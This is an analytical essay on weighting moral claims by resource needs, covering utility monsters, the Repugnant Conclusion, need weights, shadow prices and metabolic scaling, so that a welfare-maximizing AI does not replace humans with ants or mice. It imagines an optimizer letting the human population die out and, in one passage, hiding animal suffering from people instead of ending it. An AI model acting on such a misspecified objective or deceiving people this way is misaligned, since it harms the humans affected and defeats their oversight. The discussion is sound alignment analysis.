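# Weighting moral claims by resource use to stop an optimizer from favoring the cheapest minds

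## Why counting every being equally favors the cheapest ones

Resource-based moral weighting is a proposal for how an agent that maximizes welfare should count the welfare of very different creatures. People usually have a very capable AI in mind, but the reasoning applies to any optimizer, meaning any agent that picks the outcome that scores highest on a stated objective. Suppose the objective is the total welfare of all sentient beings, human or not, where a sentient being is one that can feel and so can fare well or badly. Some of these beings need far more resources than others. An optimizer that counts them all equally has a reason to stop supporting those that need the most, including humans. The proposal corrects for this by giving a human more weight than an ant, in proportion to how much more a human needs.

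A being's moral weight, w, is the number that multiplies its welfare, u, before everyone's welfare is added up. Under equal weights, w is the same for every sentient being, so we can set it to 1. This doesn't imply that an ant's life holds as much welfare as a human's. Researchers who compare species often use "moral weight" differently. *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, by the research organization Rethink Priorities, uses it to mean an animal's capacity for welfare, which is the gap between the best and worst states it can be in at a time, multiplied by its lifespan. The organization pictures animals as buckets of different sizes, and a given amount of welfare counts the same in any bucket. In our notation, the size of the bucket limits u, while w stays at 1.

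Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare. That sum can grow because lives get better or because there are more of them. The philosopher Derek Parfit saw that, on this view, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* recounts. If each person in the larger population has a hundredth of the welfare, the total is greater once there are slightly more than a hundred times as many people. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion and could not accept it. But in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues hold that a theory of population ethics need not avoid it to be acceptable.

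In 1974, Robert Nozick raised a different objection to utilitarianism. He imagined a utility monster, a being that gains far more welfare from anything it consumes than other people lose by giving it up. If an apple brings an ordinary person one unit of pleasure and the monster a hundred, a welfare maximizer gives the monster the apple and, by the same reasoning, everything else.

### The selection rule

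Give an optimizer a budget R of a single resource and several kinds of being to spend it on. Keeping one being of a given kind costs c and gives that being welfare u, which enters the total with weight w. If the optimizer keeps n beings of a kind, they cost n × c and add n × w × u to the score. Each unit of budget spent on that kind therefore adds

w × u / c

to the score, and the last unit adds as much as the first. So the optimizer gains nothing by spreading its budget around. Whenever it moves a unit of resource from a kind with a lower ratio to a kind with a higher one, the score goes up, and it can keep doing this until the kind with the highest ratio has everything. The best attainable score is R times that highest ratio.

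When every being has the same weight w, the optimizer ranks kinds of being by u/c, their welfare per unit of resource. Suppose a being of kind A needs 100 units of resource and has welfare 10, while a being of kind B needs 1 unit and has welfare 0.2. With 1,000 units, the optimizer can support ten As, for a total welfare of 100, or a thousand Bs, for a total of 200. Splitting the units equally between the two kinds gives 150. The optimizer therefore keeps no As, even though each A has fifty times the welfare of a B.

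The rule is exact only when welfare and resource use per being stay constant as numbers grow. It would fail if beings crowded each other, if one species needed another, or if a second resource ran out at a different rate. A mixture of kinds could then be the best choice. Otherwise, a mixture can be optimal only when two kinds tie. Need weights, which are proportional to what each kind of being needs, are an attempt to create such ties.

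Nozick's utility monster wins by this same ratio. It has a large u, but a tiny c would give it the same advantage, so a creature with modest pleasures can also be a utility monster if it uses few enough resources.

### Ants

One example from debates over what objective to give a very capable AI compares ants with humans. Earth has an estimated 20 quadrillion ants (2 × 10^16) and roughly eight billion humans, or about two and a half million ants per human. If an ant's welfare is as great as a human's and the two have equal weight, human welfare is already a negligible share of the total.

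The optimizer can also change population sizes. An ant needs roughly one ten-millionth of the resources a human needs, so all the ants alive today use about as much as two billion people would. The resources that now support humanity could support another 80 quadrillion ants. Replacing humans with ants would multiply the total score by about five, so the optimizer lets the human population decline to zero, humanely if possible. If another rule forbids extinction, it keeps a breeding population of perhaps a hundred people.

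By the same arithmetic, the optimizer should also replace ants with something smaller. Ants are large for animals with nervous systems; the nematode *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, has only 302 neurons. The replacements would continue until the optimizer reached the sentient creature that needs the fewest resources, so whoever defines sentience in effect chooses which species fills the planet.

An ant probably has less welfare than a human, but an optimizer would still favor ants unless an ant's welfare were below one ten-millionth of a human's. If it were a thousandth, ants would produce ten thousand times as much welfare as humans from the same resources.

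Rescaling everyone's welfare to a common range, which theorists who worry about utility monsters sometimes propose, makes the problem worse. They set each being's zero at the level below which it would rather be dead, then stretch or shrink its scale so that the distance from zero to its best possible state is the same for everyone. A variant equalizes the standard deviation of welfare under normal circumstances. Nobody can then claim a larger share because their joys are more intense. But every being at the top of its range now contributes the same amount, so the ratio of welfare to resource use, u/c, reduces to 1/c, and the being that uses the fewest resources wins outright. Beings such as ants become the utility monsters, because rescaling equalizes welfare per head while the optimizer compares welfare per unit of resource. A digital thermostat uses very few resources, and Shulman and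 Bostrom (2020) object in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that methods giving the preferences of all agents an equal say may give it the same weight as a psychologically complex mind.

### One species on a fixed budget

So far each being has come with a fixed cost. In practice an optimizer also decides how well to keep the beings it has, and a toy model, made up for illustration, shows how that decision goes. There is one species. A member that receives resources c has welfare

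u = ln(c/c0),

where ln is the natural logarithm and c0 is the amount of resources at which life is exactly neutral, neither worth living nor worth avoiding. Below c0 welfare is negative. Above it, every doubling of resources adds the same amount of welfare, about 0.69, so extra resources do less and less good per unit. The budget R is 1,000 c0.

If each being gets c, the budget supports R/c beings, and with equal weights their total welfare is (R/c) × ln(c/c0). Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives ln(c/c0) = 1. The optimizer therefore gives each being e × c0, or about 2.72 c0, and supports about 368 beings with welfare 1 each, for a total of about 368.

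| Resources per being (in units of c0) | Number of beings | Welfare of each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 990 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.69 | 347 |
| 2.72 | 368 | 1.00 | 368 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.30 | 230 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.61 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.91 | 7 |

The best row, with 368 beings, is far from the Repugnant Conclusion. A population of 990 with lives barely worth living scores almost as badly as a single being given the whole budget, because nearly all of the budget goes to bringing lives up to neutral. Long before Parfit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Henry Sidgwick held that a utilitarian should want population to grow until total happiness peaks, rather than stop when average happiness does. A total utilitarian must still say that some enormous population at welfare 0.01 would be better than these 368 beings, but it would need about 37,000 beings, more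 than a budget of 1,000 c0 can support.

The forum post *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* makes this point for population theories in general. A theory can rank a huge drab world above a small happy one and still not recommend the huge drab world when resources are limited. The post's example is a theory that multiplies average happiness by the logarithm of population size. In the toy model, that theory favors about 32 beings with welfare of about 3.5 each.

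Diminishing returns keep the members of a species out of squalor, but they don't stop the optimizer from replacing that species with one that needs fewer resources. Suppose we add a second species with the same welfare curve but a neutral point of 0.1 c0, a tenth of the first species'. The optimizer now keeps about 3,680 members of the second species, at welfare 1 each, and none of the first. Even if the second species had only a fifth of the welfare at every level of comfort, its total would be about 736, twice the most the first species can reach.

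The same reasoning applies among humans. One commenter on the forum post pointed out that a total utilitarian with fixed resources would favor killing the people who are worst at turning resources into happiness and replacing them with people who are better at it. Another replied that a society run this way might live in constant fear, in which case a consistent total utilitarian would probably oppose the policy. That is a fair answer for humans, who can anticipate the threat. It is much weaker for mice, and it barely applies to an optimizer that only declines to replace humans as they die of old age.

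### The same problem in population ethics

*The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023) extends Parfit's argument about population size to ants. It starts by comparing a million people who have a million units of pleasure each with two million people who have 999,999 each. Many people would choose the two million. Four million people with 999,998 each looks better still, and if the series continues, it ends in an immense population with one unit each. Sebo then argues that, all else equal, utilitarians should bring about a large population of ants rather than a small population of humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total.

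The version with ants is much less unrealistic than the all-human series. In the all-human series, the population has to double nearly a million times and ends at a number with some 300,000 digits, so nobody will ever face that choice. The ant version needs quadrillions of ants, and that many already exist.

Sebo supposes that beings with bigger brains and longer lives tend to have a greater capacity for welfare, but his conclusion still holds because smaller animals can be numerous enough to make up the difference. He also extends it to creatures that may not be sentient, and calls this "Pascal's bugging". (In the original "Pascal's mugging", a mugger persuades a victim to hand over money by promising an astronomical return that the victim thinks astronomically unlikely.) An optimizer that is unsure whether microbes feel anything will multiply their possible welfare by the probability that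 they do. In the selection rule, u shrinks by that factor, and the rule still favors microbes if c shrinks by more. Limiting moral weight to sentient beings is then even less of a defense, since the optimizer no longer needs proof that a creature is sentient to count it.

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept the rebugnant conclusion in theory. Rejecting it means giving up hedonism, the summing of welfare, or the duty to maximize, and he would rather keep all three. He also doubts that humans judge this question well, given their self-interest and their trouble grasping large numbers. In practice, he expects two things to keep the conclusion from applying for now. Humans know little about how to give insects good lives, and humans probably have to survive if anyone is to look after the far future well. Both points are reasonable for present-day people, but neither would do much to restrain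 a capable optimizer. Sebo grants that ignorance about insects can lessen as knowledge and power grow. Being needed to look after the future also protects humans only while they are useful.

O'Brien (2024), in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, comes closest to describing the selection rule. He imagines a "population engineer" who wants to maximize total welfare without favoring any species. She would find the species with the highest "efficiency of welfare production", his term for the rate at which a species turns resources into welfare, and create as many of its members as she could. His candidate is the mouse, partly because hardly anyone doubts that mice are sentient. A human eats about 1.8 kilograms of food a day and a mouse about 3 grams, so one person's food could feed 600 mice. Even if a human enjoys a meal a hundred times as much as a mouse does, feeding mice produces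 six times as much welfare from the same amount of food.

A hundredfold gap is generous to humans. Researchers at Rethink Priorities put pigs at a little over half the human welfare range and chickens at about a third, and from this O'Brien guesses a quarter for mice. Mice would then produce 150 times as much welfare as humans per kilogram of food. The guess is rough, since the researchers had not estimated a range for mice, and a happy mouse needs more than food. But mice would match humans per kilogram of food even at one six-hundredth of the human range, which leaves a lot of room for error. Their short lives don't change this. A mouse may have 160 times less welfare over its lifetime than a human, largely because it lives two years rather than eighty, but a dead mouse stops eating and another takes its place.

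O'Brien mainly adds that the animal case is harder to dismiss than Parfit's. Defenders of total utilitarianism have replied to Parfit that crowding people together could lower total welfare, and that the Earth probably could not hold the trillion or more people a real Repugnant Conclusion would require. Controlling human reproduction to reach that population would also be monstrous. These replies mostly fail for small animals. Farms already raised between 250 and 600 billion crustaceans in 2017, in conditions that may well make their lives not worth living, and breeding mice in captivity is easy and raises fewer moral objections. O'Brien accepts that a world of mice may be socially impossible, because most people are not total utilitarians and would refuse to cooperate. But this obstacle would not stop an optimizer powerful enough to act without their cooperation.

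He also tries the opposite assumption, that music, philosophy and the other higher pleasures are worth so much that humans are the most efficient species. The engineer then paves over the wilderness to make room for more people, and other animals become a waste of resources. Valuing human welfare more highly therefore changes which species the engineer favors, but the resulting world still contains very little besides that species.

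Even on that assumption, humans may not remain the most efficient source of welfare for long. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds, if they can have welfare at all, could get far more of it per unit of resource than humans do, since they might run faster, need fewer resources to maintain and feel pleasure without the limits that evolution put on ours. They also consider what size of mind an optimizer would build. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds; if it grows faster, the best use is a few giant ones. It would be something of a coincidence if minds of exactly human size produced the most welfare per unit of resource.

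For any species that already exists, u and c are facts about the animal. A designer can be wrong about them but can set only w.

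## Setting weights so that no species is favored

An AI engineer who posts as RogerDearnaley tried to set w so that an optimizer would have no reason to replace one species with another. He published the attempt on December 27, 2023, as part 5 of *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, a sequence of posts about whose welfare a very capable AI should promote. The ant example above comes from that post. About a decade earlier, he had spent a good part of a year on the problem for a science fiction novel and decided it was basically impossible. He wrote the post after a conversation convinced him that this wasn't obvious to other people.

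Dearnaley treats an ethical system much as an engineer treats software, as something people design for a society and judge by what happens when the society uses it. So he starts with the outcome he wants, an optimizer that favors neither small nor large animals, and works back to the weights that would produce it. He counts as sentient any multicellular animal that has several neurons and seems to use them to sense things and act on what it senses. That covers nearly every animal except sponges, so the weights have to work for tens of millions of species.

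### Why the weights have to follow resource needs

Giving smarter animals more weight may not stop ants from outweighing humanity. Dearnaley uses the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, as a stand-in for intelligence. He compares them to the parameters of an artificial neural network, whose abilities improve by a similar amount each time the number of parameters doubles. This suggests weights that grow with the logarithm of synapse count. A human has about 10^14 synapses and an ant about 10^8, so their weights are 14 and 8. With two and a half million ants per human, the ants still outweigh humanity by about 1.4 million to one, whatever the base of the logarithm.

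Making weight proportional to synapse count, rather than to its logarithm, would greatly reduce the ants' advantage but not remove it. One human would count for as much as a million ants, but a human uses the resources of ten million, so ants would still produce ten times as much weighted welfare from the same resources.

Dearnaley concludes that nothing works except weights that rise in direct proportion to resource needs. We can check this with the selection rule. Suppose every being has the same welfare, and its weight is its resource need c raised to some power a. Each unit of resource then adds an amount proportional to

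c^a / c = c^(a − 1)

to the score, and this is the same for all sizes of animal only when a is exactly 1. When sizes differ this much, even a small departure matters. With a = 0.9, ants beat humans by a factor of five. With a = 1.1, humans beat ants by a factor of five, but then whales beat humans.

In the exchange that prompted the post, another commenter objected that philosophers broadly agree only that sentience is enough for some moral consideration. The commenter added that giving animals some consideration need not lead to human extinction. Dearnaley accepted this when the amount of consideration was left unspecified. He worried about any weighting within a few orders of magnitude of equality, and on his figures he is right. An optimizer that valued one human at ten thousand ants would still get a thousand times as much value from ants as from humans.

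The simplest weights he suggests are average adult body weight and average calorie intake over a lifetime, which aren't proportional to each other. Either way, every member of a kind of animal gets the same weight, called a need weight, which is proportional to that kind's standard need, s. A person who eats twice as much as the neighbors therefore doesn't count twice.

Need weights create a tie only if beings of every kind have the same welfare. Dearnaley ensures this by first rescaling each being's welfare to a common range. Used on its own, that step turned ants into utility monsters. Without rescaling, a designer who wants a tie has to set w in proportion to s/u. Oddly, this can give animals extra weight for being bad at turning resources into welfare. If two species have the same needs but one gets only half as much welfare from meeting them, each of its members must have twice the weight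 of a member of the other.

### Pricing a basket of needs

Body weight and calories are crude measures, because animals need many things and some are scarcer than others. In his refined version, Dearnaley would estimate how much of everything an average member of a species needs over its lifetime, including each chemical element, energy, space, and peace and quiet. He would value each item by its scarcity and add up the values. The weights should then give every species the same welfare per unit of total resource value. Someone would have to make these estimates for every species, including the many that biologists haven't discovered.

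This can be restated as a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem in which the score and the limits are all simple weighted sums. Let n_j be the number of beings of kind j, c_ij the amount of resource i that each of them needs, and R_i the budget of resource i. The optimizer chooses the populations to maximize

the sum over all kinds j of w_j × u_j × n_j

subject to a limit for each resource i:

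the sum over all kinds j of c_ij × n_j is at most R_i.

The shadow price of a resource in such a problem is how much one more unit of it would raise the best attainable score. McCarl and Spreen (2020), in *Duality in Linear Programming*, describe these prices as the marginal value of each resource. The price is zero if the optimizer has some of the resource left over, so only a binding resource, one that the optimizer uses up completely, can have a positive price. In Van Roy and Mason's example, a factory that makes cars and trucks runs out of capacity for stamping metal and assembling engines. An extra 1 percent of stamping capacity is worth about $681,000 to the factory, and an extra 1 percent of engine assembly capacity is worth about $92,000. Slightly more of its other capacities would be worth nothing.

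We can also use shadow prices to work out which kinds of being survive. We value everything one being needs at the shadow prices and compare the total with what that being adds to the score, w × u. When the optimizer has found the best populations, no kind adds more than the resources it needs are worth. The kinds it keeps add exactly that much, and kinds that add less disappear. LINDO's *Analyzing Solutions*, a guide to optimization software, has an example with three products. The best plan makes 60 units of one, 30 of another and no video recorders, because each video recorder would use resources worth $3 more than it earns.

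In this notation, Dearnaley wants w × u to equal the value of the basket for every species at once, so that the optimizer never gains by replacing one species with another. As a made-up example, suppose there are 100 units of energy, 100 units of land and three kinds of being, each with a welfare of 1.

| Kind | Energy needed | Land needed | Basket value at 0.25 per unit of either |
|---|---|---|---|
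| X | 3 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Z | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.05 |

Under equal weights, the optimizer keeps 25 Xs and 25 Ys, which use up all the energy and land and give a score of 50. One more unit of either resource would raise the score by 0.25, so that is the shadow price of each. A Z adds 1 to the score but uses resources worth 1.05, so the optimizer keeps none. If we raise the weight of a Z to 1.05, it adds as much to the score as its resources are worth, as Xs and Ys already do. The optimizer can then keep 25 Xs and 25 Ys, about 48 Zs, or various mixtures of the three, and the score is always 50.

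### An exact tie or nothing

This tie is very fragile. Suppose there is a single resource with a budget of 1,000 units and two kinds of being with the same welfare, one needing 100 units and the other needing 1. The beings that need 1 unit have a weight of 1.

| Weight of a large being | Score with 10 large beings | Score with 1,000 small beings | What the optimizer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 990 | 1,000 | Only small beings |
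| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Any mixture that uses the whole budget |
| 101 | 1,010 | 1,000 | Only large beings |

An error of 1 percent in either direction wipes out one of the two. This gets worse with more species, because the optimizer picks the one whose weight is most overstated. Suppose we estimate the needs of ten million species, and our estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of just 1 percent. The most overstated weight will then be about 5 percent too high, and that species will get the whole budget because of our measurement error.

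Even perfect weights would not protect anyone. In the middle row, a world with ten large beings scores exactly as well as a world with none. The optimizer therefore has no reason to prefer either world, and the slightest extra consideration could decide between them. If humans turned out to be slightly harder to look after than estimated, the optimizer would choose a world without them.

Dearnaley notes that a species with a slightly wrong weight would start to shrink. He proposes raising each member's weight as the population falls, so that a shrinking species becomes more attractive to the optimizer.

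### No more kinds than scarce resources

Without exact ties, the number of kinds that survive can't exceed the number of binding resources. To survive, a kind must break even at the shadow prices, and only binding resources have shadow prices above zero. With two binding resources, the two prices can take values at which two kinds break even, but a third kind would break even at those prices only by coincidence.

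LINDO's example fits this because it has two binding resources and its best plan makes two of the three products. In the toy example, energy and land are both binding, and X and Y survive under equal weights. There can also be fewer survivors than binding resources. If a Z needed 1.9 units each of energy and land instead of 2.1, the optimizer would replace all the Xs and Ys with about 53 Zs.

Dearnaley lists carbon, oxygen, hydrogen, nitrogen, phosphorus, sunlight and land area among the resources that would still be limited in a very rich civilization. If those seven were the only binding constraints, the optimizer would keep at most seven of the tens of millions of animal species. A ban on extinction would add a minimum population for each species, but the optimizer would hold all but a handful of species at that minimum.

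Like the selection rule, this result assumes that beings don't crowd or depend on each other. With crowding, the optimizer might keep many more species, since the first few thousand members of each would be worth more than the last few thousand. But crowding and ecology, rather than the weights, would then preserve most of the variety.

### Prices that depend on the mix of species

Another problem with the priced basket is that the prices can't be known in advance. Dearnaley wants to price each resource by its scarcity, but scarcity depends on which animals are using the resource, which the weights were supposed to determine.

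Suppose the toy world, without Zs, starts with 33 Xs and no Ys. They use nearly all of the energy but only a third of the land, so a designer would base the weights on energy use alone. An X needs three times as much energy as a Y, so it would get three times the weight. If the world had instead started with 33 Ys and no Xs, land would be the scarce resource, and a Y would get three times the weight of an X, even though the animals and the budgets of energy and land are the same. The weights also partly lock in the starting mix. With the first set of weights, the best mixes use up the energy, and at least half of the beings in each are Xs. With the second set, at least half are Ys.

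Solving the linear program and looking at its shadow prices won't help the designer correct the prices, because almost any prices pass this test. Suppose the designer picks any positive prices for energy and land and sets every weight to the value of that kind's basket. Then every population that uses up both resources gets the same score, and an extra unit of either resource adds exactly the price the designer picked. If energy had been priced at a hundred times as much as land, the shadow prices would have the same ratio. So the designer needs a reason from outside the optimizer for choosing one set of prices.

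New technology can also break the tie. In the three-species example, with weights of 1, 1 and 1.05, a slightly larger supply of energy doesn't break the tie, because the shadow prices stay at 0.25. But if a new power source raises the energy budget from 100 to 400, energy is no longer binding and its shadow price drops to zero. Land is then the only binding constraint, and the Xs need the least of it, so the optimizer keeps 100 Xs and nothing else. In Van Roy and Mason's factory example, a large increase in engine assembly capacity similarly moves the best combination of cars and trucks to a new point.

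Dearnaley acknowledges that when the available resources change, the designer must either recalculate everything or accept that the optimizer will start altering the mix of species. Recalculating keeps the species tied, but then how much a Y's pain counts could change because someone built a better power station.

### What the rule would require

Suppose someone does find weights that work. Dearnaley imagines a civilization so rich that it spends $1,000,000 a year on the well-being of each human. Each ant gets 10 cents a year, in proportion to its needs. At today's populations, that comes to $8 quadrillion a year for humans and $2 quadrillion for ants. Ten cents won't buy an ant much individual attention, but Dearnaley guesses that it would cover something like public health for ant nests, and perhaps tiny conveyor belts for short trips.

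Predators are a harder case because they are usually within a few times the size of their prey, so the two have roughly equal weights, and the prey have a strong interest in not being eaten. Species tie under these weights on the assumption that they live side by side without affecting each other. A lion that eats antelopes adds its own welfare to the total and subtracts theirs, so the optimizer would do better with antelopes alone. Dearnaley suggests two solutions. Predators could go extinct, apart perhaps from a small breeding population of each species, or someone could feed them something that isn't sentient, such as vegetable protein, vat-grown meat or the bodies of prey animals that have died of old age. Many snakes eat only food that wriggles, so their food would have to wriggle without having a nervous system.

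Feeding carnivores may not be enough to stop them from hunting. Lions stop when well fed, but house cats keep hunting, so small robots would have to follow many of the world's carnivores and keep them from catching anything. Most of these carnivores are animals other than lions and cats, including beetle larvae a quarter of an inch long and water fleas of about a millimeter.

Letting predators die out would be simpler, but other species depend on them in ways that are hard to replace. When people removed wolves from most of Europe and North America, deer multiplied and stripped the bark from young trees, and many plants and insects disappeared with the forests they lived in. Some returned after the wolves came back. In the sea, almost every animal big enough to see eats other animals, so an ocean without carnivores would look nearly empty.

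Internal parasites are smaller than their hosts and carry less moral weight, but they can't live on vegetable protein. Keeping them alive would require growing living host tissue without working neurons, which Dearnaley compares to intensive care. He is more willing to let parasites die out. The guinea worm, which burrows through human flesh for months, is already close to extinction because of a campaign led by Jimmy Carter, and he has never heard anyone complain about it.

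Once nothing starves, falls ill or gets eaten, every species needs birth control. A pair of salmon lays thousands of eggs. If nearly all the young survived, one pair could restock a whole river, but the next generation would all be siblings. So every pair would have to keep breeding, with just over two viable eggs each. Genetic engineering could help with some of this, though Dearnaley wouldn't want to change animals so much that they would die out if civilization collapsed. He suggests engineering predators so that a drug in their food suppresses the urge to hunt, and the urge returns after a few days without the drug.

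Any formula that gives tiny animals some weight would lead to most of this work. Need weights matter here because, unlike equal weights, they are meant to keep all these species in existence.

### The synapse cutoff

To reduce the work, Dearnaley considers giving no weight to any species whose average adult has fewer than about a billion synapses. Above that line, weight would again be proportional to body mass or resource needs, perhaps phased in gradually. All mammals and birds would count, along with most reptiles and many fish, but almost no insects would, except possibly bees. An ant has about a tenth of the required synapses, so ants would qualify only if someone could show that a nest is a collective mind with at least ten times the synapses of one ant. Animals below the line would matter only if they were useful to animals above it, as food or as part of an ecosystem.

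With the cutoff, the robots would not have to guard water fleas, and there would be far fewer baskets to price, but the weights of the remaining species would still have to match their needs exactly. The position of the cutoff is also hard to defend. A cutoff of 10^13 synapses would exclude most mammals other than primates, whales, dolphins and elephants, with dogs right on the border, and cat owners would want a justification for excluding cats. Drawing the line around vertebrates, or around vertebrates other than fish, would be just as arbitrary. Dearnaley acknowledges this, and argues that one more arbitrary setting is acceptable in a system that already has millions.

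He also calls need weights "a large and blatant fudge factor" and says that no moral intuition supports them. One reader of the post asked why he was working so hard on a simple measure that nobody values. Given his approach to ethics, he can answer that the weights are there to prevent a bad outcome. The more serious complaint, it seems to me, is that they are a poor safeguard because they work only when set exactly right.

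Dearnaley concludes that the project failed, though he doesn't think it physically impossible. A society with superintelligent AI, cheap nanotechnology and advanced genetic engineering might eventually manage it, but to get it right the first time it would have to simulate the whole planet down to microscopic organisms, perhaps on a computer the size of a moon. He therefore urges people not to put anything like it into the goals of a first superintelligence, especially one they can't correct afterwards. He adds that anyone who does try should include a fallback that returns all moral weight to humans as soon as things start to go wrong.

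### Moral weight on loan from humans

For now, Dearnaley falls back on something close to current practice. Animals have no moral weight of their own and gain some only because humans care about them. In the notation used here, w is zero for a cow and 1 for a human, and the cow's suffering counts toward the total only because it lowers the welfare of people who mind it. This removes the incentive to replace humans with ants, because without humans the optimizer would have no reason to value ants.

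People lend moral weight to animals very unevenly. They give most to animals that are large, fluffy or clever, or that have big eyes that trigger parental instincts. Fish get less, insects less still, and animals too small to see get almost nothing. The loan also depends on whether anyone is watching. Most countries prosecute people for holding cockfights, while slaughterhouses kill chickens every day. Dearnaley explains this by saying that such laws are really about human consciences, and that a farm animal's loan runs out when it enters the killing area. Loans can also grow. Nature documentaries make distant animals visible, and environmental campaigners have persuaded many people that a species matters in itself, so each remaining member matters more as the species nears extinction.

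An optimizer could exploit the part of the loan that depends on visibility. If people are upset only by the suffering they see, hiding it raises their welfare as much as ending it does, and often takes fewer resources. People who care about the suffering itself would object to being fooled, but an optimizer that measures only how they feel would miss the objection. One commenter on the post was more hopeful, and expected richer and better educated people to find it monstrous to let animals suffer when there were other options. That is plausible for cows and chickens, but harder to imagine for worms on the ocean floor.

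Two years later, in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), Dearnaley again asked whose well-being an AI should look after. He answered that it should look after every human equally and, "to some extent", other living members of human society, such as dogs and cats.

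## Choosing what to measure: body mass, metabolic rate or total footprint

Dearnaley offers body weight and calorie intake as simple measures of what an animal needs, and leaves the choice between them open. Gram for gram, a mouse burns far more energy than a horse, so counting calories instead of kilograms gives mice much more moral weight relative to horses. Neither measure includes the resources people use outside their bodies, such as fuel for heating and transport. A total footprint would include them, and this changes the moral weight of humans more than anything else in this section.

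### How energy use grows with size

Metabolic rate is the energy an organism uses per unit of time, in watts. Biologists relate it to body mass with a power law,

B = B0 × M^k,

where B is metabolic rate, M is mass, B0 is a constant that sets the overall level and k is the scaling exponent. If k is 1, doubling an animal's mass doubles its energy use. If k is below 1, larger animals use less energy per kilogram. Relations of this kind between body size and other traits go by the name of allometric scaling.

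In 1838 Sarrus and Rameaux argued that the exponent k should be 2/3 for warm-blooded animals, because they lose heat through their surface, which grows more slowly than their volume. In 1932 Max Kleiber fitted a power law to 13 data points, for animals ranging from a dove to a steer, and got an exponent of 0.74. He later rounded this to 3/4, partly because that was easier to calculate on a slide rule, as Ilker, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) recount in *Physical Approaches to Metabolic Scaling in Living Systems*. The rounded figure became known as Kleiber's law.

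The modern data are much larger. *The metabolic rate of the biosphere and its components* (Hoehler, Mankel and colleagues, 2023) compiles more than 10,000 measurements on over 2,900 species. From bacteria to whales, k is 0.95, so energy use is almost proportional to body mass (measured as carbon). Within mammals, k is only 0.73, and a blue whale uses about a hundredth as much energy per gram as a pygmy shrew. For fishes k is 0.86, and for insects it is 0.66. B0 also differs between groups, so their lines on the graph sit at different heights, and a single line through all the groups is steeper than the lines for mammals, fishes or insects.

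### What happens when the measure and the scarce resource differ

To see how the exponent affects an optimizer, suppose there are two species whose members have the same welfare. A small animal weighs 1 kilogram and uses 1 unit of energy. A large one weighs 100 kilograms and, with the exponent k at 0.75, uses 100^0.75 units, or about 31.6. The limiting resource is either energy, with a budget of 1,000 units, or body material such as carbon and phosphorus, with a budget of 1,000 kilograms.

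| Binding resource | Weights proportional to | Score with only small animals | Score with only large animals | What the optimizer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Body mass | 1,000 | 3,162 | Only large animals |
| Energy | Metabolic rate | 1,000 | 1,000 | Any mixture that uses the whole budget |
| Material | Body mass | 1,000 | 1,000 | Any mixture that uses the whole budget |
| Material | Metabolic rate | 1,000 | 316 | Only small animals |

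When every animal has the same welfare, weighting by mass makes the score proportional to total biomass, and weighting by metabolic rate makes it proportional to total metabolic power. An optimizer maximizing biomass with limited energy will favor animals that burn little energy per kilogram, while one maximizing power with limited material will favor animals that burn a lot.

If one animal is r times as heavy as another, the wrong measure favors one of them by a factor of r^(1 − k). For a mass ratio of ten million, that is about 56 if k is 0.75 and 2.2 if k is 0.95. Even a factor of 2.2 is too large, because an error of 1 percent is enough to wipe out a species. Body mass and metabolic rate are special cases of the priced basket in which only one resource has a positive price, so each works only if that resource is the binding one.

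### Which mass, and which metabolic rate?

Even body mass is ambiguous, because animals contain different amounts of water. Dry matter makes up 4 percent of a jellyfish's weight and 40 percent of an insect's, according to figures from Hoehler and colleagues that Grilo (2026) quotes. A kilogram of live jellyfish and a kilogram of live insects count the same by fresh weight, but the insects count ten times as much by dry weight. Dry weight is the better measure if carbon is scarce and water isn't.

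Biologists normally measure metabolic rate in an adult that is resting, fasting and not pregnant. A mammal or bird must also be at a temperature where it uses almost no energy to warm or cool itself. Ilker and colleagues describe how researchers trained an orca for several months to rest under a hood placed over its blowhole, for up to half an hour at a time. The orca is the largest animal in their dataset with a measured rate, and the figures for bigger whales are extrapolated from smaller species.

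Resting metabolic rate measures the energy an animal needs when inactive. Animals in the wild typically use two to four times as much, as Clarke (2025) notes in *The contribution of metabolic theory to ecology*, and the exponents relating metabolic rate to body mass also change.

| Group | Exponent at rest | Exponent in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals above 150 grams | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Birds | 0.64 | 0.66 |
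| Reptiles | 0.76 | 0.89 |

If one reptile is a thousand times heavier than another, switching from resting metabolic rates to rates in the wild makes its relative moral weight about 2.5 times as large. The rates in the wild seem the better choice, since an optimizer that cares about welfare would presumably let animals move around. But Clarke has them for only 55 reptile species, and nobody knows how they scale with body mass in invertebrates, which make up most animal species.

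A cold-blooded animal's metabolic rate roughly doubles when it warms by 10°C, so researchers convert measurements to a common reference temperature, often 25°C. This works for graphs, but if a designer weighted moral claims by the converted rates, choosing 35°C instead would roughly double the weight of every fish, reptile and insect relative to every mammal.

Most species have no measured metabolic rate, so a designer would have to estimate it from body mass, and biologists disagree about the exponents. For insects, Hoehler and colleagues give 0.66 and Clarke gives 0.82. If one insect has a thousand times the mass of another, the two exponents give estimates of the ratio between their metabolic rates that differ by a factor of three. *Intraspecific Versus Interspecific Scaling of Metabolic Rate*, an analysis of over 3,700 measurements, reports an overall exponent of 0.768. This is close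 to Kleiber's figure, but the paper treats it as an average over groups that scale differently, not as a universal constant.

Species of the same size also differ in how much energy they use. Suppose these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. Among ten million species, the one that uses the least energy for its size would then need about a thirty-seventh of what the formula predicts. Its weight would be about 37 times too high, and an optimizer with limited energy would give it the whole budget.

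### Metabolic rate as a measure of welfare

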